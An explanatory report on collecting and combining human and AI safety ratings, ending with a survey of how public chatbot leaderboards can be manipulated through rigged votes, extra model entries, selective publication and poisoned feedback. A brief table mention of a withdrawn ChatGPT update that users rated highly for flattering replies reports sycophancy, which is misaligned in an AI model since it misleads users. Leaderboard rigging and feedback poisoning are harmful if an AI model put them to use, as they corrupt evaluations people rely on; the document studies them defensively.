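An operator can look for raters who copy AI answers by running the items through popular models and checking whether any raters repeat one model's unusual mistakes. Matching ordinary answers doesn't show copying, because careful people and good models often agree. Telling raters plainly whether they may use AI also helps, as does asking them afterwards whether they did, with no loss of pay for saying yes.

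### AI models as substitute raters

If raters may be copying a model, an operator might prefer to use the model openly and save money. Nakamura and colleagues give the best case for doing so. Thirteen AI models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers applied the same written rules to texts from 14 political science studies. Every model except the weakest, an older one, agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less often. However, the tasks were yes-or-no classifications of political texts, the three students wrote the paper, and their labels could be wrong even where the models agreed with them.

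He and colleagues compared one human at a time with the pooled ratings of the rest, and found that the best AI judge from each of three earlier studies scored below the humans overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. Earlier studies had suggested that AI judges beat humans on the items people dispute most, but those studies compared the AI with a pooled human label and the humans with each other's individual ratings. This favours the AI, as the fact-checking comparison favoured Allen's crowd. People in He's study were rating qualities such as readability on a scale, which leaves more to personal judgement than a yes-or-no rule, and this may explain much of why the result was less favourable than Nakamura's.

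Results on safety itself are mixed:

- On the DICES conversations, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found that GPT-4's labels tracked the average human rating better than 81% of individual raters did. But GPT-4 could not predict which ethnic group would find a conversation more unsafe.
- In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), AI judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm.
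- In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's labels for replies in South Asian languages agreed with those of 18 bilingual raters at a kappa of 0.64.

Movva compared GPT-4 with one rater at a time, and an average of several people would have been harder to beat. GPT-4 was also consistently more lenient than the crowd. It rated 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe, 17 of them because the chatbot's advice on a sensitive subject seemed harmless. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but a single label from a model still can't show how ratings differ between groups of people.

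Some published figures for agreement between human raters and AI models are not fully independent. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, one trained person labelled 2,123 conversations and agreed with the AI models at a kappa of 0.59. The person then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers, and the revised labels became the standard for judging models. Agreement with those labels therefore partly reflects the models' influence on them.

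Many ratings from one model are not equivalent to ratings from a crowd. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory to AI raters and separates variation between models, between prompts and between repeated runs. More runs reduce only the variation between runs. The choice of model can matter a great deal, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) found. An operator who uses AI raters should therefore combine models from different developers and vary the wording of the prompt.

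Operators can also use disagreement between models to decide which items to pay people to rate. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed most on the texts that divided humans, and they suggest sending those texts to human reviewers. Operators should also send reviewers a random sample of the items on which the models agree, because models, like people, can all make the same mistake.

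## Combining ratings into a verdict

Suppose 20 people rate one chatbot reply. Four of the 16 raters in group A call it unsafe, as do three of the four in group B. The verdict depends on how the operator combines the ratings.

| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 7 of 20 = 35% unsafe | Safe |
| Equal weight for each group | (25% + 75%) / 2 = 50% unsafe | Tie |
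| Worst-affected group decides | 75% of group B | Unsafe |
| Alarm at 30% of all raters | 35% is above 30% | Unsafe |

The ratings can't show which verdict is right, because each rule rests on a judgement about whose opinion counts and which mistakes matter most.

### Whose opinion counts

A majority vote is easy to defend because it counts every rater equally, although the choice of raters can decide the result, as the lynching tree conversation showed. But a small group can lose every vote even when it is unanimous. If all four raters in group B had objected, a majority would still have needed seven objections from group A. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) warns that majority labels can systematically underrepresent minority raters, and that models trained on those labels can pick up the same bias.

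Weighting the groups equally makes each rating from group B count as much as four from group A. The result then depends on how the operator defines the groups. If the operator split group A into younger and older halves, with 25% objecting in each, the average of the three groups would be 42% and the reply would pass.

Under a worst-group rule, a reply is judged unsafe if any one group objects to it. This suits replies that could hurt one group in particular, such as a joke that relies on a stereotype, but with few raters per group, the rule can flag a reply by chance. If 40% of the people in a group would object, at least three of four raters drawn from it will object 18% of the time. With ten such groups, this will happen in at least one group 86% of the time. The rule therefore needs far more than four raters per group.

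An operator can also combine these rules. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to train a model for the greatest total benefit while capping the harm to any person or group. A labelling scheme could similarly pass a reply only if fewer than half of all raters and fewer than 60% of each group object. Somebody still has to choose the 60%. (Community Notes uses a bridging rule, which rewards approval from raters who usually disagree.)

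### False alarms and missed harms

A threshold rule also has to weigh two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks a harmless reply, and a missed harm lets a dangerous one through. If h is the probability that a reply is harmful, blocking it makes sense when

h > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed harm).

If a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A threshold of 30% implies that a missed harm is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and one of 10% implies it is nine times as bad.

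However, the share of raters who answer "unsafe" does not equal h. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and five independent raters each flag 80% of the harmful replies and 20% of the harmless ones.

| "Unsafe" votes needed to block | Harmful replies missed (of 50) | Harmless replies blocked (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 55 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.3 | 250 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.02 | 639 |

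Blocking a reply after two "unsafe" votes instead of three catches 2.6 more harmful replies but also blocks 195 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if one missed harm is worse than about 76 false alarms, which may be true of poisonings but not of rude jokes. When exactly two raters vote "unsafe", they make up 40% of the reply's raters, but the reply has only a 1.3% chance of being harmful because harmless replies are so much more common. An operator needs items with known answers to find out how likely a reply with a given vote share is to be harmful.

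A threshold can also be easy to miss. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) describes its toxicity labels as majority votes, but it averages six ratings on a five-point scale and labels a post toxic if the average exceeds 2.5. If four raters choose 2 and two choose 4, the average is 2.67, so the post is labeled toxic even though most raters put it below the middle of the scale.

### Weighting raters by reliability

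All these rules treat a toxicologist and a bored teenager in the same group alike. If the operator knows how accurate each rater is, it can do better. Suppose raters err independently and a rater with accuracy p is equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies. The best weight for that rater's vote is then the log-odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or about 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or about 0.405, so five of them have a combined weight of about 2.03. The accurate rater therefore narrowly outvotes the five if they all disagree with that rater. When safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the accurate rater is right in about 54% of such disputes, and adding a sixth 60% rater to the other side would reverse the result. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is right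 40% of the time has a negative weight, so that rater's vote for "safe" counts as evidence for "unsafe".

Operators rarely know these accuracies. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing any correct answers, in work on errors in patient records. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of labelled video clips, used the method in four steps, which for safety ratings would be:

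1. Guess a label for every reply from the ratings, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and estimate each rater's error rates, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" replies.
3. Recompute the labels, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Separate error rates matter because raters fail in different ways. Suppose a rater flags 80% of the replies currently labelled unsafe and 5% of those labelled safe. An "unsafe" vote from this rater multiplies the odds that a reply is unsafe by 0.80/0.05 = 16, while a "safe" vote multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If a rater always votes "unsafe", the first ratio is 1/1, so the vote doesn't change the odds. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains.

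*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a later, simpler model of raters that is now widely used. MACE assumes that on each item a rater either tries, and is then always right, or spams, choosing a label out of habit regardless of the item. It estimates how often each person spams and which labels that person then favours. On three sets of language-labelling tasks, MACE was 93%, 94% and 99% accurate, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority vote. It also estimates how certain each label is. When the researchers withheld the least certain 10% of labels, accuracy on the first two tasks rose to 95% and 97%. A safety operator could send replies with uncertain labels to specialists.

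Simulations suggest larger gains when some raters are bad. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three, five or seven simulated raters labelled each product. Dawid and Skene's method beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points, and by 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as raters who don't recognise a danger would. Weighting each rater by a single reliability score barely improved on majority vote. However, the simulated raters made their errors independently, which is the condition these methods depend on most.

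### When the majority shares the error

None of the four steps involves checking the ratings against the correct answers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this kind of agreement-based estimate "a popularity contest for labels". *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method assumes independent errors, but errors are not independent when raters all trust the same fluent prose.

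Suppose ten people rate 100 replies. Ten replies are obviously dangerous and everyone flags them. Another 20 contain a chemical hazard that only three raters recognise, and the other 70 are harmless. The majority labels those 20 hazardous replies "safe", so in step 2 the three informed raters each appear to have raised 20 false alarms on 90 safe replies, while the other seven appear perfect. Step 3 therefore gives less weight to the informed raters' warnings and keeps all 20 wrong labels. More rounds don't correct these labels, and the model ends up giving them a higher probability than a seven-to-three vote would justify.

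The same kind of model can work even when most users are almost always wrong. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, simulated 50 users labelling 200 real remarks from one of Meta AI's safety datasets, with five users per remark. In the harshest case, 90% of the users were trolls. When trolls reversed 95% of their labels, the model still recovered the correct ones with high accuracy, because reliably wrong users are as informative as reliably right ones. When the trolls answered at random, the model did very badly, sometimes worse than majority vote.

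The model could only sort the remarks into two clusters, and Ilagan had to assume that the larger one was the safe one. That assumption is reasonable for a decent chatbot's own replies but not for a collection of attempts to provoke unsafe replies. A few known answers would show which cluster is safe. They wouldn't correct the verdicts on the 20 chemical hazards unless they included hazards of that kind, because the seven uninformed raters are right about everything else.

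Like cut-offs for agreement with the majority, reliability scores can make honest dissenters look careless. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested MACE and two other scores on the DICES raters, including the 19 dropped for careless work. The scores worked best when the researchers removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of raters, about five people at most. Removing more raters moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters. The careless raters whom the scores could detect mostly gave the same answer over and over, while many other careless raters looked just like honest ones. MACE normally reduces a rater's weight instead of removing the rater, but a dissenter with a very low weight has almost no effect on the result.

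### Strict and lenient raters

Differences in strictness mostly cancel out when the same people judge both chatbots. But if a harsh rater judges most of chatbot X's replies and a lenient one judges most of chatbot Y's, X will look worse even if the two are equally safe. For example, the harsh rater might give X an average of 6 on a ten-point danger scale, while the lenient rater gives Y an average of 4. If the harsh rater scores 2.5 points higher than the lenient one on replies that both have judged, adjusting for that difference lowers X's average to 3.5, which is below Y's.

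The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, makes this correction for all raters at once. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. For a rater choosing between one point on a quality scale and the point below it,

log-odds of the higher point = output quality − difficulty of the question − rater severity − threshold for that point.

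If a lenient rater is equally likely to choose "good" or "fair", a rater one unit more severe chooses "good" 27% of the time. The thresholds can differ between raters, so the model can detect raters who use only the middle of the scale. Raters have to be linked by shared items, either directly or through other raters, or the model can't separate a rater's harshness from the poor quality of a batch of replies.

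Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. On raw averages, a system trained on human-written summaries ranked above one trained on human feedback. A statistical model that did not account for differences between raters reversed that order, and accounting for them caused larger changes in the ranking. The choice of method therefore affected the ranking, but nobody knew the summaries' true quality, so there was no way to tell which ranking was most accurate.

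Anyone reading severity estimates should also check which direction they run. In Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses 50,070 social media comments rated for hate speech by 11,143 people, a "severe" rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful, which most people would call lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol also had nine AI models rate some of the comments. The models' ratings agreed closely on whether a comment called for violence (an alpha of 0.76), but the points on the answer scale were out of order, so a higher point did not reliably mean a stronger judgement. Averaging ratings on such a scale makes little sense, even when raters agree closely.

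The greater danger for safety ratings is that correcting for strictness can also remove differences in values. If group B objects to many replies more often than group A, the model will estimate that B's members are strict and discount their objections. That is appropriate if they misread the instructions, but not if the replies hurt them more. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* clusters raters who share a perspective on racist texts and gives each cluster its own scale of severity. An operator could similarly correct for strictness within each group and leave the difference between groups visible.

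### The surprisingly popular answer

Reliability models learn from many items, so they can't help when a minority of raters has special knowledge about just one item. For that case, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, suggest asking every rater for an answer and for the share of other raters they expect to give each answer. The operator then chooses the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than the raters predicted.

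Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly answer "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg answer "no" and expect to be outnumbered. Because both groups predict many "yes" votes, "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally confident.

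Now take 100 raters of the bleach reply, 30 of whom know about chlorine gas. The 70 who don't know answer "safe" and predict that 90% will do the same. The 30 answer "unsafe", but realise that few people know the chemistry and predict 75% "safe". The average prediction is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.5% safe.

Only 70% actually answer "safe", so "unsafe" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

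Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so gave the method little information. The art questions may be the most similar to safety ratings. An art professional shown a $100,000 artwork had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals got it right only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for each person. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. A majority of safety raters may miss harmful replies in the same way, since they all know that most replies are harmless.

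The method can pick an informed minority's answer only if its members realise they are a minority. If the 30 assume that everyone has heard of chlorine gas and predict that only 20% will answer "safe", the average prediction falls to 69%. The actual share of "safe" answers, 70%, is slightly higher, so the method picks "safe".

A misinformed minority can also win. Suppose ten of 100 raters believe a false rumour that a harmless ingredient is toxic. They answer "unsafe" and predict that 85% of raters will answer "safe". The other 90, who haven't heard the rumour, answer "safe" and predict that 97% will do the same. On average, raters expect 4.2% to answer "unsafe", but 10% do, so "unsafe" wins. Prelec and colleagues prove that their method finds the best answer if raters reason ideally from the available evidence, but acknowledge that misleading evidence can produce a wrong answer. They also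 warn that raters can cheat by predicting few votes for the option they want to win, and suggest rewarding accurate predictions.

When "unsafe" is the surprisingly popular answer, a safety scheme should have a specialist check whether it reflects a chemist's knowledge or a rumour. The result isn't useful in this way when the dispute is about values. Later researchers have extended the surprisingly popular method from single questions to rankings, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) does so without asking anyone to rank every option.

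### Averages that resist hostile ratings

Some raters may give a score they don't believe. Suppose 100 people rate a dangerous reply on a ten-point danger scale. The honest raters split about evenly among 7, 8 and 9, and the hostile ones all answer 1 to make the reply look safe. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest 10% of ratings and averages the rest.

| Hostile ratings out of 100 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
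|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 30 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7 |

With ten hostile ratings, the trimmed mean discards all of them and ends up slightly low only because it also discards ten honest 9s. With 30 hostile ratings, some remain after trimming and lower the mean. The median stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as fewer than half of all ratings are hostile.

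That guarantee is weak when honest raters are split. If 45 of them answer 2 and 45 answer 9, the mean and median are both 5.5. Adding ten hostile raters who answer 1 lowers the mean to 5.05 and the median to 2.

These formulas also cannot distinguish hostile raters from expert ones. If ten of 100 raters recognise a chlorine gas hazard in an output and rate it 10 while everyone else rates it 2, the mean is 2.8, and the trimmed mean and median are both 2. An operator who uses the trimmed mean or median should therefore look at the extreme ratings before ignoring them.

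### Removing the reason to misreport

Honest people may also exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. A rater who thinks a reply deserves a 6, but sees the average heading for 4, can pull it closer to 6 by answering 10. If the verdict is the median and it is below 6, answering 10 instead of 6 doesn't change it, because either answer counts as one rating above the middle. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting.

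This is harder to achieve when ratings train a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters who compare outputs so that a developer can train a model to satisfy them as well as possible on average. In one small example, the model must choose between two actions with two features. Suppose the actions are replies and the features are detail and caution. Reply a scores ½ on both, while reply b scores ¾ on detail and 0 on caution. One rater values only detail and the other only caution. If both are honest, reply a gives a total satisfaction of ½ + ½ = 1 and reply b gives ¾, so the developer trains the model to choose a. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, the apparent total for reply a drops to ½ while the total for reply b stays at ¾, so the developer trains the model to choose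 b. The first rater's actual satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and the other's falls from ½ to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the benefit of one existing training method. A method designed to protect the worst-off rater can also be manipulated. They also prove that any fully strategyproof method, which gives raters no incentive to misreport, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is 10%.

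The proof relies on a classic theorem that any strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater gives a very bad result if the other nine want the opposite, and two fixed options may both be bad for everyone. The proof limits what a method can guarantee in the worst case, and the typical loss could be much smaller.

Separate yes-or-no votes on individual replies can still be strategyproof, meaning that no rater gains by voting dishonestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this holds provided that an extra vote for an option never hurts it. All four rules for groups A and B meet that condition. But these votes don't measure how strongly raters feel. If six raters each gain one point from a reply and four each lose five, a majority vote approves it despite a net loss of 14 points. The operator could ask raters how strong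 their preferences are, but that would again give them a reason to exaggerate.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method is a compromise. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much that person values every feature, and how uncertain the estimate is. It then takes the median across raters for each feature and trains the model that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. If raters answer honestly, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most roughly proportional to

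√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the operator doubles the number of raters, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

The method escapes the 1/k limit only by assuming that raters' preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that their comparisons cover everything the model might do, and that the model can adjust each feature independently. The choice between replies a and b breaks the last assumption, because more detail there means less caution. Many safety decisions involve a similar trade-off between helpfulness and caution. A strategyproof rule also doesn't protect against people who sincerely want a dangerous reply to pass, or against one person voting through many accounts.

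### Publishing the split and still deciding

Every rule for combining ratings discards information, so an operator has a strong case for publishing the whole distribution. For the reply rated by groups A and B, the operator would report that 4 of 16 raters in group A and 3 of 4 in group B called it unsafe, instead of reporting only "safe". Readers can see that the groups differ and that group B is tiny, and they can apply their own rule. The maker of a homework helper for children might block anything that 10% of raters object to, while a company selling software to toxicologists might accept replies that a much larger share object to. Later researchers can estimate each rater's reliability or strictness only if the operator has kept the individual ratings, with a code number for each rater.

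But a distribution of ratings doesn't settle what to do. When a user asks how to clean bathroom tiles, the chatbot's developer has to send the answer or withhold it, and a reward model needs a number to train on. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that collecting everyone's preferences separately doesn't determine how to combine them. If the operator publishes no rule for doing so, whoever uses the data next will choose one, probably a majority vote out of habit.

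An operator should therefore publish both the split and the verdict, and fix the rule before anyone sees the ratings. Someone who chooses the rule afterwards can get either verdict from the same 20 people's ratings. The rule can differ by type of question. For hidden chemical hazards, it could weight raters by their scores on known hazards of the same kind. For a joke about someone's religion, it could count each group's raters equally and set the share of any one group that is enough to block the joke.

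## How coordinated raters and users distort AI ratings

A rule that gives no single rater a reason to lie can still fail if one person votes through fifty accounts, or if a company chooses which of its scores to publish. Ordinary users can do similar damage without meaning to, for example by giving high ratings to flattering answers from a model that learns from those ratings.

The signs in the table are only reasons to look closer, since each can have an innocent cause.

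| Distortion | Aim | Access needed | Possible signs | Largest effect and type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged votes | Move one model up or down | Many votes, and a way to recognise anonymous models | Accounts whose votes nearly always help one model | About 20 places, in simulation |
| Skewed requests | Favour a model that is strong in one area | Many requests and votes | A sudden cluster of similar requests | 15 places, in simulation |
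| Extra entries | Get more chances at a high rank, or hold rivals down | Permission to enter models | Near-identical models | 15 places, in simulation |
| Selective publication | Show only the best score | Private testing | Many unnamed models before a launch, then a falling score | 27 private variants in live use; benefit disputed |
| Poisoned feedback | Change what a model tells everyone | An ordinary account, if the developer trains on feedback | Many ratings of near-identical exchanges | False answers after 100 to 200 ratings, in small trained models |
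| Sincere approval of bad replies | None | None | User ratings rise while expert testers object | A withdrawn ChatGPT update, in live use |

### Rigging votes on a public leaderboard

Anyone who wants to promote a model on Arena must first work out which anonymous answers came from that model. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time.

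The obvious way to cheat is to wait for the target model to appear and vote for it. This is slow on a site with more than 190 models, because each contest involves only two and the target appears in about 1% of contests. Min and colleagues showed that votes in the other 99% can also help the target, because Bradley-Terry ratings all depend on one another.

Suppose model A has beaten C in 60 of 100 contests, which puts A about 70 points above C. Model B has beaten D in 61 of 100, which puts B about 78 points above D. C and D have split their own 100 contests evenly, so their ratings are equal and B ranks above A by about seven points. Now somebody adds three votes for C against D. C's rating rises above D's by

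400 × log₁₀(53/50) ≈ 10 points.

A's wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent than B's wins do, so A moves about three points ahead of B, although neither model appeared in the new contests. On a real leaderboard, each model meets many opponents, so three such votes would have a far smaller effect. But in every contest, a manipulator can choose the result that most helps the target.

Min and colleagues tested vote rigging by adding simulated votes to about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models and recalculating the ranking. In a demonstration with about 27,000 new votes, rigging lifted Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, by 15 places, while ordinary voting lifted it by one. With 20,000 rigged votes, a manipulator who knew every model's identity could raise targets by about ten places on average, compared with four when the manipulator rigged only the contests that included the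 target. Targets rose by five or six places even when they appeared in none of the new contests.

Those conditions favour the manipulator. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier that made mistakes, the average gain was three to five places. Min and colleagues kept their votes off the live site, so their results show that the scoring method is vulnerable, but not that anyone has exploited it on the site.

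Published estimates of the votes an attacker needs range from hundreds to more than 10,000, partly because researchers count different things. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* uses "votes" only for contests that seem to involve the target and "interactions" for all the contests an attacker goes through. Min and colleagues call every interaction a vote. If the target appears in 1% of contests, 10,000 interactions include only about 100 votes on the target, so the same attack could be reported as taking 100 votes or 10,000.

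A manipulator who rigs only the contests that include the target model needs more than 10,000 interactions to raise a low-ranked model by one place and more than 20,000 to do the same for a high-ranked one. Min and colleagues report that rigging every contest can improve a model's rank with hundreds of interactions. Fewer are needed because their method uses the contests that the simpler one wastes. The figure of hundreds is not for the 15-place rise.

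### Why a few votes can decide first place

Some rankings are so close that removing a few existing votes would change them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed those votes and recalculated the ranking to check the result.

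| Contests | Removals that changed first place | Share of all contests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| WebDev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena kept one version of GPT-4 ranked above another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets affect ratings strongly because each result pulls a rating by the difference between what happened and what the Bradley-Terry model predicted. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls its rating up by 0.1 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.9, so one loss offsets nine wins.

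None of this is evidence of rigging. The people who cast those two votes may simply have preferred the weaker model's answer, perhaps because the stronger one had misread the question. The search picked the two most influential votes out of more than 57,000, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The basketball results are nearly as fragile, and few people would conclude that somebody fixed the games. The result does show that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so a user had no good reason to choose between them by rank.

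MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so its leading models may be further apart in score.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to reversed and added votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they could change first place by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. The number for added votes matters most for an open website, because visitors can add votes but can't edit the records. Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two votes, so these searches can miss a smaller set. The results therefore give an upper limit on a ranking's corruption tolerance, the number of forged or altered votes it is guaranteed to withstand, but they don't guarantee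 that it can withstand any smaller number.

Published margins of error help only partly. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested swaps in which the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. These took 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the swap required removing 19 votes instead of two, which is still only 0.03% of the votes.

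A site's routine decisions can have larger effects than these. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Careless voters can also disturb a ranking without coordinating. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites research by Zhao and colleagues in which making 10% of the votes bad shifted a model by up to five places. Huang and colleagues explain that these bad votes were random, like those of people who click without reading.

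### How much protection more votes give

In the example with models A to D, three votes were enough because C and D had met only 100 times. If they had split 10,000 contests evenly, putting A ahead would have taken 214 votes for C. The rating depends on the ratio of wins to losses, so the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number already cast.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found the same pattern in simulations with about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Whether they cut the data to a quarter of its size or doubled it, rigging the same percentage of votes raised a model's rank by about the same amount. Raising a model two or three places typically took under 2% of the votes, or fewer than about 2,000. At 2%, the same gain on Arena's text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, would take about 185,000 rigged votes,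 although that leaderboard is far larger than any dataset the researchers tested. A specialised leaderboard with 100,000 votes would need only 2,000.

However, the total doesn't reliably show how easily any one model's rank can be changed. Models rose most easily when several others ranked just above them, because a small change in rating then moved them past the whole group. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had been in more contests.

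Up to 10,000 strategic votes moved some models up as many as 20 places. Fleisig and colleagues assumed the manipulator could recognise the models. Their own methods identified most models whose weights are public with more than 80% precision, but managed only 40% to 50% for OpenAI's closed models. Guessing would have given 25%.

Manipulators can raise a model's rank by asking only for things it does well, then voting honestly for the better answer. They don't need to recognise any model. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when researchers added contests in a single language, and 500 added contests were enough to start moving ranks. Real users who share a language or profession could have the same effect by accident, so an unusual mix of requests doesn't prove intent.

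### Extra entries and selective publication

A company can also improve its position without casting a vote. If it enters two copies of one model, each gets its own set of votes, and the luckier copy will probably rank above where a single entry would have. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a simple case in which n companies have equally good models. If one enters k copies and the rest enter one each, its chance of first place is

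k / (k + n − 1).

With ten companies, five copies raise that chance from 10% to 36%, although nobody's model has improved.

Hays and colleagues then ran simulations based on Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026. They treated the scores as exactly right and generated honest votes, so only chance could change the order. Some models gained at least seven places from a single extra copy. Gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, where chance matters more. Close scores also made it easier to gain places. The model in first place had only a 58% chance of beating the one in 20th, a gap of about 56 points.

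Extra entries can also change how other companies' models rank. Adding copies of a model that loses to one competitor but beats that competitor's rivals gives the competitor more wins than its rivals. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, ten such copies lifted one model from 19th place to fourth, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. Combining copies with skewed requests moved one model up by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

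Private testing lets a company hide the model variants that scored lower by chance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million contests and 243 models on the leaderboard then called Chatbot Arena. They report that a few companies could test many variants anonymously and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had asked Arena why one of its models appeared so rarely.

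Arena disputed much of this. It said that every developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Arena also argued that testing helps developers find their best model. That is a fair point if the variants really differ, but luck also raises the winning score, and this causes the bias.

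That bias shrinks as each variant receives more votes. For a model that wins about half of n contests, the rating's standard error is roughly 347/√n points, ignoring ties and uncertainty about its opponents' ratings. With 3,000 votes, that is about six points. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be two standard errors too high, which is about 13 points with 3,000 votes each and about 40 points with 300.

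Singh and colleagues illustrated boosts of more than 100 points, but Arena objected that these came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the same rough formula gives. The boost shrinks gradually as new users vote. After 2,000 fresh votes on top of the original 3,000, three-fifths of it remains, or nearly seven points. That is as large as the gap between Arena's top two chat models in November 2026.

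If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Readers who see the label know to be careful, but it may be removed before the boost from lucky test scores is gone. Hays and colleagues point out that developers gain nothing from those scores if the public ranking uses only fresh votes.

Singh and colleagues also put identical copies of a model on the live site to see whether their scores would differ. Arena replies that the scores, 1,069 and 1,054, have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher score benefits from this noise.

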